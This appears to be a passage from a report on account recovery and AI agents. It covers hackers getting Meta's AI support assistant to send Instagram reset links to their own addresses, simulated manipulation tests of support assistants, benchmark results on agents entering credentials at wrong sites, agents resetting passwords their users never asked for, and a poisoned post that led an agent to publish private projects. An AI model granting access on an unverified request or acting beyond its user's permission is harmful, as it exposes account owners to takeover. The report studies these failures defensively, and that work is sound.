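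The researchers opened 71 accounts in August and September 2022, then told support staff that they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They still had access to the email inbox but deliberately did not use their saved backup codes. They got back into 37 accounts (52%), lost 30 and received no answer about the other four. Thirteen of the lost accounts were at sites that asked for identity documents or similar records, which the researchers declined to send. If sending them had worked in all 13 cases, the success rate would have been 70%. The accounts were new and barely used, so these figures are a rough guide to how real owners fare.

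An owner would welcome those 37 recoveries, but many show that the second factor gave little protection. Access to the inbox was enough in 26 of them, including some where email was the second factor. Four sites switched off the second factor at the first request without asking any questions. At two others, staff asked for the owner's approval but sent the question to the person who had made the request. Three sites imposed a wait of 3 to 14 days and sent repeated warnings, which would have given a real owner time to object.

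Support staff also disagreed about how to handle a nearly empty account. Some saw no harm in letting the researchers back in, while others saw no harm in making them start again with a new account.

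## AI support assistants that can reset accounts

The support staff who answered Amft and colleagues read each request and judged it themselves. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has moved part of that work to an AI system. Meta's users had long struggled to reach a human after losing an account. In a March 2024 letter published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2024), a group of US state attorneys general asked Meta how many account takeovers it had seen in five years and how many staff it had to prevent them and answer complaints.

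In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta conceded that its support had not always met expectations and announced that it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook. It also reported that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30% that year. This is a relative increase, and Meta gave no starting rate, so the rise could have been from roughly 20% to 26% or from roughly 60% to 78%.

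Meta launched its AI support assistant on 19 March 2026. Meta (2026) promised help "from start to finish", usually with a reply in under five seconds, and said the assistant could reset passwords. Most of the assistant's actions were available on Facebook first, with Instagram to follow. But Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in to either service, starting with certain cases in the US and Canada.

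Those users are the difficult ones because they have not yet shown the service any evidence of who they are. Meta's product page also lists changing contact information among the assistant's functions. This is convenient for someone who has logged in, but if a stranger could do it, they would receive the account's next reset link.

### The Instagram takeovers

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, published on 1 June 2026, was the first report that hackers were using the assistant to take over Instagram accounts. The accounts hijacked around that time included the long-dormant Obama White House account and those of the cosmetics retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. MacRumors (2026) also listed the accounts of Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher, and the developer who owned the short username @albert. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the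 hackers posted pro-Iranian images on two of the accounts and boasted of seizing short usernames worth more than half a million dollars. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reported that Meta confirmed the Obama White House account had been hacked but disputed that the hackers had used this flaw.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a flaw in High Touch Support, a tool that let users locked out of Instagram request a password reset link by email. The system should have checked that the email address belonged to the account, but it didn't, and it sent the link to whatever address the requester gave. The requester could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication.

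The dates of the abuse are less certain. Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives 17 April as the start and 31 May, 44 days later, as the discovery. But 404 Media reported that hackers had known of the flaw since March, the month the tool launched. Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the abuse, and a spokesman said on 1 June that the problem was fixed. On 2 June, however, more users reported losing their accounts, and hackers said the method still worked. Some of those users may have lost their accounts earlier and only noticed then.

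The Maine entry lists 20,225 people affected. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote "at least" that many. But in its letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users in Nebraska an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the real owners. Meta counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no second factor, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. This leaves out owners whose password was changed but whose second factor kept the intruder out, so the number of wrongly sent links may be higher.

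The total averages about 460 accounts a day. A large share of the total may have come at the end, because instructions began to spread on Telegram on 31 May.

An intruder could read the owner's direct messages, contact details, date of birth and account history, and see linked services. Meta said it did not know what, if anything, the intruders had looked at. It offered no identity theft protection. The Maine entry lists 19 June as the date of the notices to users.

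Besides disabling the tool, Meta removed the faulty code and cancelled every outstanding reset link from it. It also put the affected accounts behind a security checkpoint that required the owner to authenticate again. Wong told Reuters getting back in took 5 to 10 minutes. Others told 404 Media they had no way to reach a human, and MacRumors reported that some could not recover their accounts through the AI either.

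### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Krebs on Security and Whittaker wrote that hackers had "tricked" the chatbot. Experts quoted in Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* called the attack prompt injection, in which an AI reads text that someone planted and follows it as an instruction. But Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and that a bug in a "separate code path" left the email address unchecked.

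The repair depends on which of the two explanations is correct. If hackers fooled the model, Meta could reduce takeovers by training it better or instructing it more firmly, but it couldn't guarantee that they would stop. Every other company with such an assistant would have the same problem. If a check was missing, a programmer can add it and prove that it works, and then it no longer matters for this request how easily the model is fooled.

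The public evidence fits the missing check better, although nobody outside Meta can inspect the code. The reports describe a plain request with nothing hidden in it. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection, and faulted Meta for letting a chatbot carry out the entire recovery process. A missing check would also explain why the hackers said they had failed against accounts with a second factor, since the login system requires that factor whatever a chatbot has agreed to. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that the method let hackers complete two-factor authentication, but Meta's letter contradicts this. Tangermann may have meant the one-time code that the system emailed to the new address.

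Meta's explanation does not justify the design. If the tool worked as intended, Meta meant it to accept a destination address without any proof from the person giving it, and with only one further check. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls", a criticism that applies under either explanation of the cause.

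### Keeping the decision out of the conversation

A language model bases each reply on the text it is given, which includes the company's instructions and everything the user types. This helps a flustered person who can't match their problem to a menu, but it also lets a user keep typing until the reply changes. A password reset needs a rule that gives the same answer whatever anyone types. Telling the model to verify people first doesn't guarantee this, because the reply also depends on what the user types.

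As with repeated calls to a help desk, an attacker's chance of success grows with each attempt. A model that refused an improper reset 99.9% of the time would have a 63% chance of allowing at least one reset across a thousand independent attempts, which software can easily make. A correct rule in ordinary code would block every attempt.

Meta has said that before it relaunches the tool, the system will check any email address against the account's existing details before a reset starts. The more general remedy is to let ordinary code outside the model decide, and to use the model only to collect the request. A service could build it like this:

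1. The assistant talks with the user, works out that they need a reset and asks for the account name.
2. It passes the account name, and nothing else, to a separate reset program. The request has no field for an email address, so nothing in the conversation can supply one.
3. The program looks up the addresses on the account, ignores any that are new, and sends the link to one of the others.
4. The assistant tells the user to check the inbox on file. It never handles the link itself.

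The rule is to send a reset only to an address that was on the account before the request. As with the phone number for a call-back, a stranger must not be able to add the address just before asking for the reset, so the program should accept only addresses that have been on the account for some time, perhaps the seven days that Google makes a new recovery contact wait.

| Who asks for a reset | Where the link goes | Result |
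|---|---|---|
| Owner who forgot the password | Owner's inbox | Owner gets in |
| Stranger who gives another address | Owner's inbox | Stranger fails, and the owner sees an unexpected link |
| Stranger who has just had an address added | Owner's inbox | The same |
| Stranger who can already read the owner's email | Owner's inbox | Stranger gets in |
| Owner who no longer has that inbox | An inbox the owner can't open | Owner stays locked out |

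The owner in the last row is the one most likely to contact support, and may be the reason Meta's tool accepted new addresses. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security listed relinking a lost email address among the jobs Meta had wanted to automate. These owners need a second rule that allows a new address only after other evidence, such as a saved recovery code, a recovery contact or Meta's existing optional video selfie. The software that runs that check should send the result directly to the reset program. If the assistant relayed it, a user could try to talk the assistant into reporting a pass.

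Ordinary code can also get the decision wrong, and Meta says the Instagram bug was in ordinary code. But a company can test such code far more conclusively than a conversation. Before each release, it can run an automated test that requests a reset link to an unknown address, which the code should always refuse. It can also count the reset links sent to addresses not on file. That count should be zero, so at Instagram the first such link would have been a reason to investigate, possibly as early as 17 April.

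### What simulated tests found

In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) tested how well voice assistants resist manipulation. They built simulated assistants for a bank, a company's IT support desk and a logistics firm, and ran each on seven models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese Qwen family. An AI caller played five characters, including an impatient customer and a supposed insider, and tried to achieve forbidden goals in up to ten exchanges per attempt. Another model read the transcripts and judged whether the caller had succeeded.

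Every experiment had two versions. The assistant could read the customer records in one, and in the other it could only send queries to the database and receive the results. The table gives the range of success rates across the seven models.

| Caller's aim | Assistant reads the records | Assistant can only query |
|---|---|---|
| Get past the identity check | 9–18% | 0% |
| Extract private data | 14–28% | 0% |
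| Gain powers the caller should not have | 6–28% | 3–15% |
| Plant false instructions | 4–19% | 7–15% |
| Waste the assistant's time | 37–72% | 45–71% |

An assistant that can read the stored answer may reveal it or accept a close match. An assistant that can only query it has to pass the caller's answer to a program that compares the two, the same division of labour as in the reset rule. The 0% means that no caller talked their way past the check, but a caller who had the right answer would still have passed, as most of the thieves who reached the IRS's knowledge questions did.

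Restricting the data helped much less with the other three aims, and planting false instructions became slightly easier with five of the seven models. For these aims, the outcome still depended on what the model could be persuaded to do. The third row matters most for account recovery, because an assistant that checks identity properly might still take an action for a caller that it should refuse. Li and colleagues recommend monitoring conversations, slowing down abusive callers and passing risky cases to a human. For actions as serious as changing an email address, a limit in code seems safer, since their results show that it achieves much more where it applies.

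The exact percentages deserve little weight. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have long surpassed. The simulated bank also instructed its assistant never to refuse help or send customers elsewhere, which probably made it more compliant. However, a company that wants its assistant to solve problems from start to finish might write similar instructions. Human callers got past the identity check more often than the AI caller did, so 9–18% may underestimate a determined person's success rate. The number of attempts is also unclear. The paper describes 50 per model for each aim, but a rate such as 10.4% can't come from 50 attempts.

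In *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS*, Walusimbi and Ssentongo (2026) tested a password recovery chatbot for a university's student records system, again only in simulation. The user gives a student or staff number, the system sends a one-time code to the contact already registered, and the user types the code into the chat. Separate software also checks the device, location and request rate, and can require further proof. This design would have stopped the Instagram takeovers, because the requester never chooses where the code goes.

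The test consisted of 1,568 simulated recovery sessions, about 996 by genuine users and 572 in mass attacks, in which one source requested more than 15 resets across different accounts within ten minutes. The chatbot verified 97.1% of the genuine users. The software detected 87.3% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, even during a simulated rush of 720 students returning at the start of term. It missed attackers who spread their requests over two or three sources, an obvious tactic for a real attacker.

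Simulated students are also easier to serve than real people. In Google's data, roughly a fifth to a quarter of real owners failed with such codes. The absence of false alarms is similarly weak evidence, because Walusimbi and Ssentongo generated both the rush and the attacks. In a real rush, 20 students in a computer room might reset their passwords from one network address, which could look like an attack.

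### Compared with a human help desk

Human support staff can also fail to verify a requester, as apparently happened at Clorox's help desk and at several of the sites that Amft and colleagues tested. The Next Web argued that a human would have verified the requester before changing an email address, but only some would have. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots and human staff can both be persuaded.

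An assistant does have some advantages over a human help desk. It runs the same steps at any hour and is under no pressure to placate an annoyed colleague. The company can also correct it everywhere at once. Meta disabled its tool and cancelled the outstanding links within a day of discovering the abuse, whereas Clorox could not be sure that its help desk would follow an updated rule on the next call.

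That uniformity also makes a flaw far more damaging. Human support workers differ, so a story that fools one may fail with the next, and each attempt takes up a worker's time. Suppose workers are fooled on 1% of an impostor's calls and each call lasts ten minutes. An impostor who made 20,000 calls would get about 200 accounts and spend more than 3,300 hours on the phone. On Instagram, the same flaw exposed every account that the tool served and that had no second factor, so 20,000 requests could yield 20,000 accounts. Anyone who read the instructions on Telegram could use the flaw, even if they were bad at deceiving people.

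Human staff may also notice an odd pattern, such as five callers in one morning asking for a new email address on an old account. An assistant that handles each conversation separately can't see that pattern, so the service has to count these requests elsewhere, as Walusimbi and Ssentongo's software does.

A service that automates support still needs some human staff for people the assistant can't help, including anyone it has harmed. These staff should have to use the same reset program as the assistant, with no way to enter a new address for a caller the assistant has refused.

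## What a user's own agent can already reach

Meta's support assistant worked for the service. In September 2026 the company also launched Muse, an AI agent that works for the user and can shop or book travel. For these errands, an agent needs access to the user's accounts, and that access also determines what it could do during account recovery.

### Four ways into an account

The simplest way to give an agent access to an account is to tell it the password. The agent can then log in at any time. This is impersonation because the service sees only the user. Many services ask for the current password before changing the email address on file, and the agent can pass that check too.

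Companies do much the same with their own agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, which are in effect passwords for software, and that only 21.9% treat an agent as having its own identity. If several agents share a key, the service's records can't show which agent did what.

An agent working in a browser where the user is already logged in doesn't need the password. After a login, the service gives the browser a session token that keeps it logged in, and treats whatever the browser does as the user's action until the session ends. The assistant built into Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, works this way. In a company post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity wrote that Comet stores credentials only on the user's device. But the assistant sends screenshots of the browser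 to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated cloud computer that stores the user's passwords in a vault, where Muse can use them without seeing them. A second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the user for permission when needed. Amazon has objected that Muse appears to capture and store its customers' credentials. Both companies could be right, since a password can be stored on Meta's machine without the model reading it. The vault protects the password, but once Muse has logged in, it has an ordinary logged-in session.

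In the last method, the agent stops at the login page and hands control back to the user, who types the password or approves a passkey. The agent then carries on. The service has good evidence that the user was present at the login, though not at anything that followed. But the user has to be available, which rules out errands that run overnight.

| How the agent gets in | What it holds afterwards | How the user ends its access |
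|---|---|---|
| Shared password | The password and a session | Change the password and log out all devices |
| Logged-in browser | A session | Log out |
| Vault | A session and the means to start another | Delete the password from the vault and log out |
| Screen handed back | A session | Log out |

An agent can stay logged in to an account after the user can no longer log in. If someone forgets a password stored in the vault, the agent may still be in the account, but it can't tell them the password because it has never seen it.

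### Passwords given to the wrong site

An agent that knows a password also has to judge where to enter it. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven models, 15 fictional services and made-up account details. In one set of tests, the user gave the agent a web address and asked it to log in. Half of the 512 cases led to a genuine site, and the rest led to a site that had no right to the details.

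The models gave account details to the wrong site in 19.9% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 76.7% (a small Llama model) of the cases where they should have refused. They failed to log in at only 0.1% to 13.7% of the genuine sites, so excessive caution was not the problem. Agents that entered a login also supplied identity and financial details when prompted. Help desks and knowledge questions rely on such details, so one mistake can weaken the account's recovery as well as its login.

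In a second set of tests, the agent was asked only to sort an inbox, not to log in to anything. Every model gave away less, mostly because it carried out fewer requests. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of doing so fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, but the share of genuine requests it left undone rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

These averages cover runs with and without safety instructions. Without them, GPT-5-mini gave details to the wrong site 71.9% of the time. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the genuine address and told the model to compare addresses, the rate fell to 22.4%. Stronger models than these seven were available by late 2026 and may do better.

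All seven models could read the passwords they were protecting. A vault can take the decision about where to enter a password away from the model, as a reset program does with resets for a support assistant, by releasing each password only at the web address it belongs to. Hiding a password from the model achieves little if the vault will fill it in on any page the agent chooses, so the vault has to check the address itself. Passkeys have this check built in.

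### Why inbox access is recovery access

People give agents access to their inboxes for ordinary tasks, such as sorting mail or finding a booking. Many services also send reset links and codes there, so an agent that can read the inbox may be able to get into accounts whose passwords nobody gave it. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that an agent with inbox access could complete a password reset its user had not asked for.

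An emailed code shows only that whoever returns it can read the inbox. Services took this as a sign that the user was present, which was reasonable when the only other likely reader was a thief. If the user's agent can also read the mail, it may return a correct code while the user is asleep, and the service can't tell which of them returned it. Even an agent that isn't malicious may do this if it decides, while working on another task, that resetting a password is the quickest way past a login page.

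Giving an agent access to a user's inbox could come close to letting it take over many of the user's accounts. Inbox access was enough to recover 26 of Amft and colleagues' 71 test accounts.

An agent can also read the user's text messages if the phone copies them to the computer where the agent works. Files can expose even more, because many people keep a scan of their passport, a list of passwords or a screenshot of their recovery codes among their documents. If recovery requires both a saved code and an emailed one, an agent with access to the documents and the inbox may have both.

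An agent's permission settings may not stop it from resetting a password. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, users choose which services Muse can reach, and it can require approval for sensitive actions such as making purchases and sending emails. A password reset involves no purchase and may involve no outgoing email, only reading a message and typing a code into a web page. For the approval requirement to cover resets, the maker would have to treat them as sensitive actions too. Meta is well placed to do this because Sentinel already checks what leaves Muse's machine.

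Users can protect themselves by having recovery messages sent to a second address that the agent can't read. But people seldom check an address they use for nothing else, so a warning about a recovery they didn't request might go unread until the waiting period is over.

### Agents that phone a company

A locked-out user would happily leave conversations like Henry Dickson's many exchanges with Amazon to an agent with a synthetic voice. There seems to be little public evidence of how contact centres treat calls from such agents. Amazon has said that shopping agents on its website should "operate openly" and respect a company's decision about whether to take part. Applied to phone calls, that rule would require an agent to announce itself at the start and would allow the company to refuse to talk to it.

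If an agent tells the help desk worker that it is an AI, the worker can choose how to respond. If it doesn't, the worker may never notice, because people are bad at recognising synthetic speech, but detection software might. An agent calling with its user's permission leaves the same traces of synthetic speech as an impostor's. The software would also flag people who use a speech device because they can't speak.

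Better detectors would not solve this. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 100,000 recovery calls use a cloned voice. If agents sent by real customers made another 1,000 of the calls, a detector that identified synthetic voices perfectly would flag 1,100 calls. If the company refused every flagged call, 91% of the callers it turned away would be customers' own agents.

An agent using a stock voice fails a voiceprint check because the voice doesn't match the customer's recording. A clone of the customer's voice might match, but, as with video selfies, the company could not accept cloned voices from honest agents without also admitting impostors.

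The company could instead treat the agent as a messenger. The agent would explain the problem and answer routine questions, and the help desk worker would then call the customer back, as for any caller. This fails if the customer has lost their phone. It also fails if the customer has an agent that answers incoming calls, because the call-back would reach the agent.

### Does a user's permission bind the service?

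A customer may want an agent to act in their account, while the company may want no agents there. Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over this in US courts since November 2025. Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet was logging in to customers' accounts without Amazon's agreement and misidentifying itself as Google Chrome. The companies dispute whether Perplexity disguised the assistant on purpose.

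The dispute is partly about the label that a browser sends to each site it visits. If Comet's label had revealed that an AI agent was at work, Amazon could have used it to block the agent. This gives makers of agents a reason not to identify their agents, at least to services that don't want them.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney barred the assistant from Amazon while the case continued, finding strong evidence that it entered customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on *Power Ventures*, in which an appeals court held a company liable for continuing to act on Facebook, with its users' consent, after Facebook had told it to stop.

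The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, lifted the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's own machine, and Perplexity's servers exchange data with that machine, not with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make its own customers criminally liable as accomplices to the access.

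That ruling addressed whether Amazon was likely to win and was not a final judgment. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

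Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Users saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent was violating terms they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

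A user's permission can protect an agent's maker from a hacking claim, at least on the facts of Comet's case, but it doesn't oblige the service to let the agent in. Muse may have less protection from that claim than Comet because it runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, and the judges left open whether a maker with more control over its agent could itself be the one accessing the service.

Account recovery is harder still. Comet's users were already logged in and nobody disputed whose accounts they were, whereas someone recovering an account is locked out and has yet to show that it is theirs. If Amazon may refuse an agent sent by a customer it recognises, it can presumably refuse one sent by someone it doesn't. Services might be more willing to accept agents that use delegation instead of a shared password, because delegation lets a service identify the agent and trace its permission to the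 user.

### What an agent can complete

In the table below, the agent has access to the user's inbox, documents and a browser logged in to some accounts, but not the user's phone. The answers cover what the agent can do, whether or not the user has asked for it.

| Recovery channel | Can the agent complete it? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Help desk call | Sometimes | The agent can supply facts from the user's mail and files. A call-back to the user's phone, or software that rejects synthetic speech, would stop it |
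| Knowledge questions | Often | Whether the answers are somewhere in the mail or files |
| Video selfie | No | The user has to be on camera, and sending a generated video would be an injection attack |
| Emailed code | Yes | Inbox access is enough, unless the service also wants other evidence |
| Saved code | Sometimes | Whether the user kept the code in a file the agent can read or only on paper |
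| Recovery contact | Not if the contact follows the rules | Apple tells contacts to give the code only to the user directly |

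## How a service can recognise an agent and its user's permission

An agent that works through its user's password, inbox or browser session is impersonating the user. If it changes a delivery address, the service records the change as the user's own, and the service can't block the agent without also blocking the user.

With delegation, the agent has its own identity. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines delegation by three things an outside party must be able to verify: that an AI agent is acting, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed the action. Delegation is like a power of attorney, where someone signs their own name on the account holder's behalf. Impersonation is closer to copying the account holder's signature, even if they don't mind.

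Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo call credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post of 27 August 2026. They also note that giving agents personal and work logins has quickly become common. A shared password works on almost any site today, but delegation works only where the service has built it.

### From login to token

OAuth, the standard behind many "connect your calendar" buttons, lets a user give one program limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing the password. It predates AI agents and is nearly two decades old, according to Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026). South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation recommends OAuth 2.1 for AI agents.

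Suppose a customer wants an agent to send back a pair of shoes, and the shop supports OAuth.

1. The agent sends the customer to the shop's own login page, with a request that names the agent and lists what it wants to do.
2. The customer logs in there, for example with a passkey. The agent never sees the password or the key.
3. The shop displays the request in plain words, such as "see your orders and request returns", and the customer approves or refuses it.
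4. The shop gives the agent a one-time code, which the agent swaps for an access token. A safeguard called PKCE ensures that only the program that started the request can make the swap.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The shop checks that the token is genuine, that it is still valid and that it covers the action.

The customer has nothing more to do after approving. South and colleagues point out that OAuth's design requires access to continue when the user is absent, which suits an agent that works overnight.

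### Reading an example token

A token is a short piece of text that the shop's login system signs digitally, so that any change to it is detectable. This is an invented and simplified one for the shoe return:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-77" },
  "aud": "shop-orders",
  "scope": "orders:read returns:create",
  "iat": 1796115600,
  "exp": 1796119200,
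  "cnf": { "jkt": "k3Vw9..." }
}
```

| Field | Stands for | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer | The shop's login system issued the token |
| `sub` | Subject | Customer 4821 gave the permission |
| `act` | Actor | Agent 77 is using it |
| `aud` | Audience | Only the shop's order system should accept it |
| `scope` | Scope | The agent may read orders and request returns |
| `iat`, `exp` | Issued at, expires | The token is valid from 09:00 to 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026, in seconds counted from the start of 1970 |
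| `cnf` | Confirmation | A fingerprint of the agent's own cryptographic key |

If agent 77 tries to change the customer's email address, the shop refuses because the scope doesn't include it. If the agent uses the token at 10:05, the shop refuses because the token has expired. Because the token names both the customer and the agent, the log can record who gave the permission and which agent used it. If the agent impersonated the customer, it would have a token without the `act` field, or an ordinary login session, and every line of the log would show only customer 4821. South notes that some systems put the agent's name in a field called `azp`, for "authorised party".

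The name "agent-77" is useful only if the shop knows who is behind it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, allowed any program to register itself and receive an identifier. South calls this a critical security flaw because the identifier need not be tied to any developer or company. Under one proposed remedy, the agent's maker would publish a description of the agent at its own web address, which the service could fetch and check.

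Limiting a token's scope protects the customer even if the agent goes wrong. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a malicious post in a public code project led an AI agent to read its user's private projects and publish their contents. One token covered every project the user could access. A token limited to the public project could not have opened the private ones, whatever text the agent had read. For the same reason, ordinary code outside the model should decide whether to allow a reset when a support assistant handles the request.

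Writing a good scope is harder for an open-ended task than for a shoe return. South and colleagues recommend fixed, machine-readable rules about which files, accounts or tools an agent may touch, because a phrase like "private emails" has no precise meaning. In their example, a user allows an agent into the folders for one project but not the financial ones. A language model turns this instruction into a rule naming each folder, and the user corrects and approves the rule. South and colleagues left it to later work to test how reliably models do this. A user who only glances at the rule would approve any mistakes in it.

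A log that traces every action to a person also reduces privacy. South warns that services could combine such records across sites into detailed profiles. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents will mean for the people they act for. Cryptography can partly protect these people's privacy by letting an agent prove a single fact, such as having permission to read a record, without revealing who its user is. South says fitting this into existing login standards is a significant challenge.

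### When somebody steals the token

Without the `cnf` field, the example would be a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. Ganesan cites a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. He also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that give AI models access to a tool or service. Of these, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

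Someone who copies a token bound to a key can't use it without the key. In DPoP, the agent creates a pair of matching keys and keeps the private one. The shop writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The agent then signs each request with its private key, and the shop checks the signature against the fingerprint. Fisher and Galluzzo write that DPoP can prevent harm from many token thefts, for people's logins as well as software. On 15 September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

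Key binding doesn't help against someone who controls the agent or its computer, because a manipulated agent still signs its requests with the right key. Ganesan proposes keeping the key in secure hardware, where no program can copy it, and having a separate program sign only for agents that it started itself. But he concedes that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, and that an intruder with administrator access would defeat the check. Even then, a narrow scope limits the damage.

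Ganesan's design also deals with agents that log in at the wrong site, as the models in CredLeakBench often did. Each key works for only one service. The software that runs the agent, not the model, reads the site's address from the live connection and includes it in what the key signs. A model that lands on a fake shop can ask for a login, but there is no key for that site.

### A permission the user has signed

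With the token above, the shop vouches for what the customer approved. A mandate carries the customer's own signature, so a company that wasn't involved in the original login can check it.

South describes how the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed, uses mandates for shopping. A user who wants running shoes for under £80 signs an Intent Mandate with that instruction. When the agent finds a pair for £72, the user signs a Cart Mandate for that purchase. If the user authorised the purchase in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase meets the stated conditions exactly. If the pair were £85, the agent would have to refer the purchase back to the user.

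South and colleagues' design links three tokens. An ID token describes the user, as in many ordinary logins. An agent ID token describes the agent and can list its limitations. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both and sets limits and an expiry date. A service can check all this with the OpenID Provider, the company that logs the user in. In their example, a text-only agent helps a doctor with diagnoses but cannot process a specialist's video assessment. If the agent logs in as the doctor, the patient portal receives no warning of this limitation. If the agent ID token lists it, the portal can ask for a person to review the video.

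Ganesan has the user sign with an ordinary passkey. At a normal login, the site sends a random value, called a challenge, and the passkey signs it. Here the challenge is a hash of the mandate, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Existing passkeys therefore need no changes. The mandate sets out:

- which agent key it covers, and how strongly the agent's device must protect that key;
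- which services the agent may use, and for what actions;
- which actions need fresh approval each time;
- whether the agent may pass the permission on;
- when it expires.

Ganesan's signing program also records every request it signs or refuses, and links the records so that deletions can be detected. An administrator could switch the program off, but this would leave a visible gap in the records. After a disputed address change, the customer could check the records to see whether their agent had made it.

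### Asking the user in the middle of a task

A permission rarely covers everything. Suppose the shop charges £15 for the return and the customer hasn't agreed to any fee. The customer is at work, and the agent is running on a server.

Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) handles this by sending the question to the user's device. The agent asks the login system for approval and includes a message describing the action. The login system prompts the user's phone, and the agent can do other work until the answer comes. Depending on the service's setup, the agent checks back periodically, or the login system notifies it or sends it the result directly. In Ganesan's version, the passkey signs a hash of the specific request, so nobody can reuse an approval of the £15 fee for another payment.

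The prompt needs an independent channel, as a help desk's call-back does, because an agent that can operate the phone could approve its own request.

Users may also stop reading the prompts. Fisher and Galluzzo compare this with attacks that send so many login prompts that the victim finally accepts one, and argue that an agent that asks too often trains its user to click "allow". South gives the example of an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of separate changes within seconds. A user who spent ten seconds on each prompt would need 50 minutes to review 300 of them.

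Most proposed remedies reduce how often users are asked for approval. A user can set limits in advance, such as a budget, and approve only what falls outside them. A service can score each request for risk and ask the user only about unusual ones. Some AI companies let users approve a whole plan before the agent starts. Ganesan restricts prompts to the actions listed in the mandate, but notes that user studies are needed to find out whether people read even those carefully. As with Muse's approval settings, these remedies protect account recovery only if someone has classed actions such as a change of email address as sensitive.

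MCP has a feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that it can be used to request passwords, which would return the agent to impersonating the user. The MCP specification advises against using the feature for sensitive information. South describes a safer version that sends the user to a trusted web page to enter the details, so they never pass through the agent.

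### Passing a permission on

The shoe-return agent might hand part of the job to a courier company's agent, which needs to know what is in the parcel but has no reason to see the customer's other orders.

| Holder | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Read all orders and request returns | In seven days |
| Courier's agent | Read the one order being returned | In one hour |

An agent may narrow the permissions it passes on but not widen them. Ganesan requires each new mandate to stay within the old one in its services, actions and expiry date, and to protect the key at least as well. If the courier's agent passed its permission to another agent, the new agent could not read a second order.

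When a shopping agent passes a task to a courier's agent, either the login system or the shopping agent itself can limit the permission handed over. With OAuth token exchange, the shopping agent requests a token with fewer permissions from the login system and gives it to the courier's agent. The login system keeps control and can easily cancel the token, but every handover takes an extra request. Macaroons and Biscuits, two other token formats, let the shopping agent make a more limited copy of its own token without contacting any other system. This is faster, but the login system may have no record of the copy.

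The order system also has to verify the whole chain back to the customer, not just the last agent in it. South considers this a hard problem when the agents belong to different companies whose systems don't already trust each other. Narrowing permissions at each step doesn't guarantee that each agent passes on the right instructions, so the courier's agent could stay within its permission and still collect from the wrong address.

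### Taking it back

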